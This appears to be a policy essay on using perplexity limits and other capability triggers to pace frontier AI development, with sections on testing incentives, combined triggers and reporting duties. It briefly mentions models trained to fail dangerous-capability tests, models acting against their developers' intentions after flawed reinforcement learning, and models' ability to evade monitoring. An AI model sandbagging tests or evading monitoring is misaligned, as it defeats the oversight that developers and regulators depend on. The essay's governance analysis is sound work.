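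OpenAI has proposed a numerical measure instead. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by the company on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

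The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The calculation uses the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

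If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity, and developers would agree not to train models that scored below it.

Perplexity has two advantages as a trigger for upstream hazards. Developers can measure it long before release, so a limit could apply to a model that never leaves the company. It also captures improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commenter from METR calls perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, although not necessarily the right one.

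Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes shared measures but objects that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

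Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and try to bring out hidden abilities.

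A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could increase the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. This shift is a kind of migration, although the work moves to another training stage within the same company.

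Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress might continue under such a limit. Among open models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially if companies put all their effort into other methods.

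Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worth having, as long as a reasonable third party decided who had complied. It would provide time, and companies could improve the measure as they learned how people cheated. They worry more that researchers could build up a stock of better training methods that the limit prevented their company from using fully. A thief or a company that abandoned the agreement could then use these methods to advance very quickly. The stock would be an upstream hazard, like a recipe in a pesticide company's files.

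Kaplan also wants to track other measures, including a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These would make cheating harder, but they would still be of little use for assessing specialised models. A protein model's score for predicting amino acids isn't comparable with a chatbot's score for predicting English. Capability triggers for biology and chemistry would each need their own tests.

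### The incentive not to test

A capability trigger can discourage testing, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model can design a dangerous toxin. If a test shows that it can, the company must spend $50 million on new safeguards, so the expected cost of testing is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million. If early knowledge would save the company only $4 million in later losses, it is better off not testing, even if the public would benefit far more from the test.

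A legislature could instead presume that a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise. The company would then pay $50 million if it did not test. Testing would give it an 80 per cent chance of avoiding that cost, so its expected cost would fall to $10 million, excluding the price of the test. The EU's AI Act has such a presumption for general-purpose models above its compute threshold.

The company would then be tempted instead to choose a weak test or train the model to fail it. An outside evaluator could choose the test and keep its details secret. But the presumption that a model is dangerous still needs a simple initial trigger, such as compute or spending, because it would be absurd to apply it to every small model.

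Another remedy is to make a positive result less expensive. If the company only had to file a report costing $100,000, the expected cost of learning the answer would be $20,000, and the $4 million benefit would easily justify testing. But a report alone doesn't make the model safer.

Perplexity, like other general measures, mostly avoids the problem, because developers measure loss in the ordinary course of training.

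### Combining triggers

Borio and colleagues recommend using entity-based and activity-based rules together where each covers a weakness in the other. A loan-to-value limit restrains risky mortgages, while a capital requirement protects the bank if some of them go bad. A comparable pair in biology would be to screen every DNA order and to impose security duties on companies that store dangerous designs. The security duties might prevent the theft of a design, and screening could stop a thief who needed to buy DNA to use it.

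Regulators can also use triggers in sequence, with a simple one to determine who must run a test and the test result to determine who has heavier duties. Suppose 200 companies cross a low compute threshold for biological models and must each run a $50,000 test, at a total cost of $10 million. If ten models prove dangerous and their developers each spend $2 million on safeguards, the total rises to $30 million. Requiring the same safeguards of all 200 companies would cost $400 million.

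This sequence reduces the incentive to avoid testing, because the test is compulsory. It still depends on a first threshold that covers the dangerous models. The rule would need fairly frequent revision if developers learned to build the same abilities with less computing power.

Ehrentraud and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with activities that are risky in combination. Under segregation, a technology company would keep its financial services apart from its other businesses, with limits on sharing data and systems. Under inclusion, the whole group would have to follow common rules on matters such as governance and resilience. Segregation is simpler, but inclusion can address more specific risks.

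An AI company could segregate dangerous research by moving it to a separate team with its own computers and tighter security. The small cryptography team that the NSA reportedly requested resembles this arrangement. Segregation would work less well if the team's main tool was a general-purpose model that everyone else in the company also used. Another employee might then make the same discovery by accident, and only company-wide duties would cover that employee's work.

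A combination of triggers can also place a decision point between training and release. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait covers in-house use, which a review at release misses. It is voluntary, and it would help only if someone examined the model during those two weeks and could extend the wait after finding a problem.

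### A wider perimeter for reporting

A government can set a wider perimeter for reporting than for full regulation. Substantial duties, such as audits or security standards, would apply only to firms or activities inside the narrower perimeter. Many others would fall within the wider one and would have to disclose only a few facts.

Some of the cases already include versions of this idea, such as the declarations of unlisted organic chemicals, the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order, and the Federal Reserve's plan to collect more data on loans to nonbanks.

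Reporting takes relatively little time. If 200 small AI companies each spent ten hours a year on a short form, the total would be 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Each company could report what kind of model it had trained, whether it had tested for certain dangers, and how it protected the results. A regulator could use the answers to see whether activity was moving to less careful firms, information the leakage calculation lacks.

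A discovery could also trigger a duty to report. Anyone who found a practical weakness in widely used encryption would have to tell a designated agency, whether they worked for a leading lab or were a student with a downloaded model. This would suit encryption better than a trigger based on firm size. It would be harder to apply to chemistry, because a single search can produce thousands of doubtful predictions. Limiting the duty to compounds that a laboratory had made and found to be extremely toxic would reduce the number of reports, but it would miss dangerous designs that nobody had made.

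Reporting duties create a security risk because spies could steal the reports, so the reports should usually leave out recipes and methods. The agency also needs staff who can understand the reports and the authority to act on them. Otherwise it may learn about a hazard early and still have no way to reduce it.

People who intend to cause harm will not report themselves. A reporting perimeter is more useful for honest companies with dangerous results, such as a laboratory that has stored a poison badly or an AI developer that does not know whom to warn. Legislators could also learn from the reports, before an accident forces a decision, that a class of firms needs heavier duties.
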